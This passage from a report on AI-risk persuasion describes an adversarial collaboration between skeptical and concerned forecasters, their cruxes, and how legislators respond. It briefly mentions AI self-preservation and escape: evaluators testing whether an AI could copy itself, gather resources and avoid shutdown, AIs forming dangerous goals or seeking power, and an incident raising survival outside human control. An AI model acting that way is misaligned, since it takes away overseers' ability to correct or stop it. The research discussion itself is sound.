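The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, which Rosenberg and colleagues took as moderate evidence that misunderstanding didn't cause their disagreement. Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of the gap between their forecasts either. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions about events by 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but knowing the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

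The groups disagreed more about the long term. Both expected very capable AI this century, but they differed on how soon it would far surpass humans in everything, how often AIs would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. A broader difference in outlook lay behind these disagreements. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven others extinct, and they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the skeptics did.

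This is strong evidence that an intelligent person can understand the case for AI risk and still reject it. It's weaker evidence about experts in general, because the institute chose participants for their strong disagreement. It recruited the skeptics from an earlier tournament, in which they had put the risk of extinction below 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in that tournament didn't materially change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share good arguments.

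Scholars in other fields also often keep their views after working with an opponent. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had done so reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and most of the others gave a complicated answer.

Many skeptics found even their own low forecasts worryingly high, and one argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. With such people, a campaign could skip the argument about probability and discuss what to do.

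### Harder to move, or already settled?

The forecasters' small shifts resemble those at the Harvard event, where people who already knew the subject changed their estimates less than newcomers did. People who know the subject may change their estimates less because they resist whatever contradicts their view, or because they have already taken the usual arguments into account. In the second case, they could still respond to new evidence.

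The concerned forecasters fit the second explanation better, because some of them changed their estimates substantially when the political response surprised them. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the skeptics, but they said they expected to change their forecasts if AI demonstrated dangerous abilities in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly strong crux with a skeptic who starts at 1% and would move to about 3.4% if the event happened, or to 0.4% if it didn't. The increase would more than triple the skeptic's estimate but leave it far below the concerned group's.

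However, people don't always change their minds when they said they would, and not every surprise is relevant. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. In July 2026, AFP reported that two Chinese companies' systems had achieved perfect scores. Both groups had expected it too late, but participants in the later project did not treat progress in many AI capabilities as a strong crux. A skeptic could have been wrong about mathematics and still doubt that AI will seek power. The Hugging Face incident is closer to what skeptics said would change their minds, although it didn't show that an AI could survive and copy itself outside human control.

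Lawmakers' views were less settled. About half of the local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and their views changed a great deal in one year. In Schiff and Schiff's experiment, legislators from states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to engage with the emails. This fits the idea that legislators who are new to AI policy are easier to reach, though those in legislatures with more staff and money also engaged much more. Fewer legislators are new to AI policy now. According to Hatz and colleagues, state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, over five times as many as in 2022.

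Experts may be swayed as much by who is speaking as by the evidence. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think it was informative mainly because people would assume that trusted colleagues who changed their minds had learned something new. If so, a skeptic who changes sides could persuade other skeptics more than a lifelong campaigner making the same argument.
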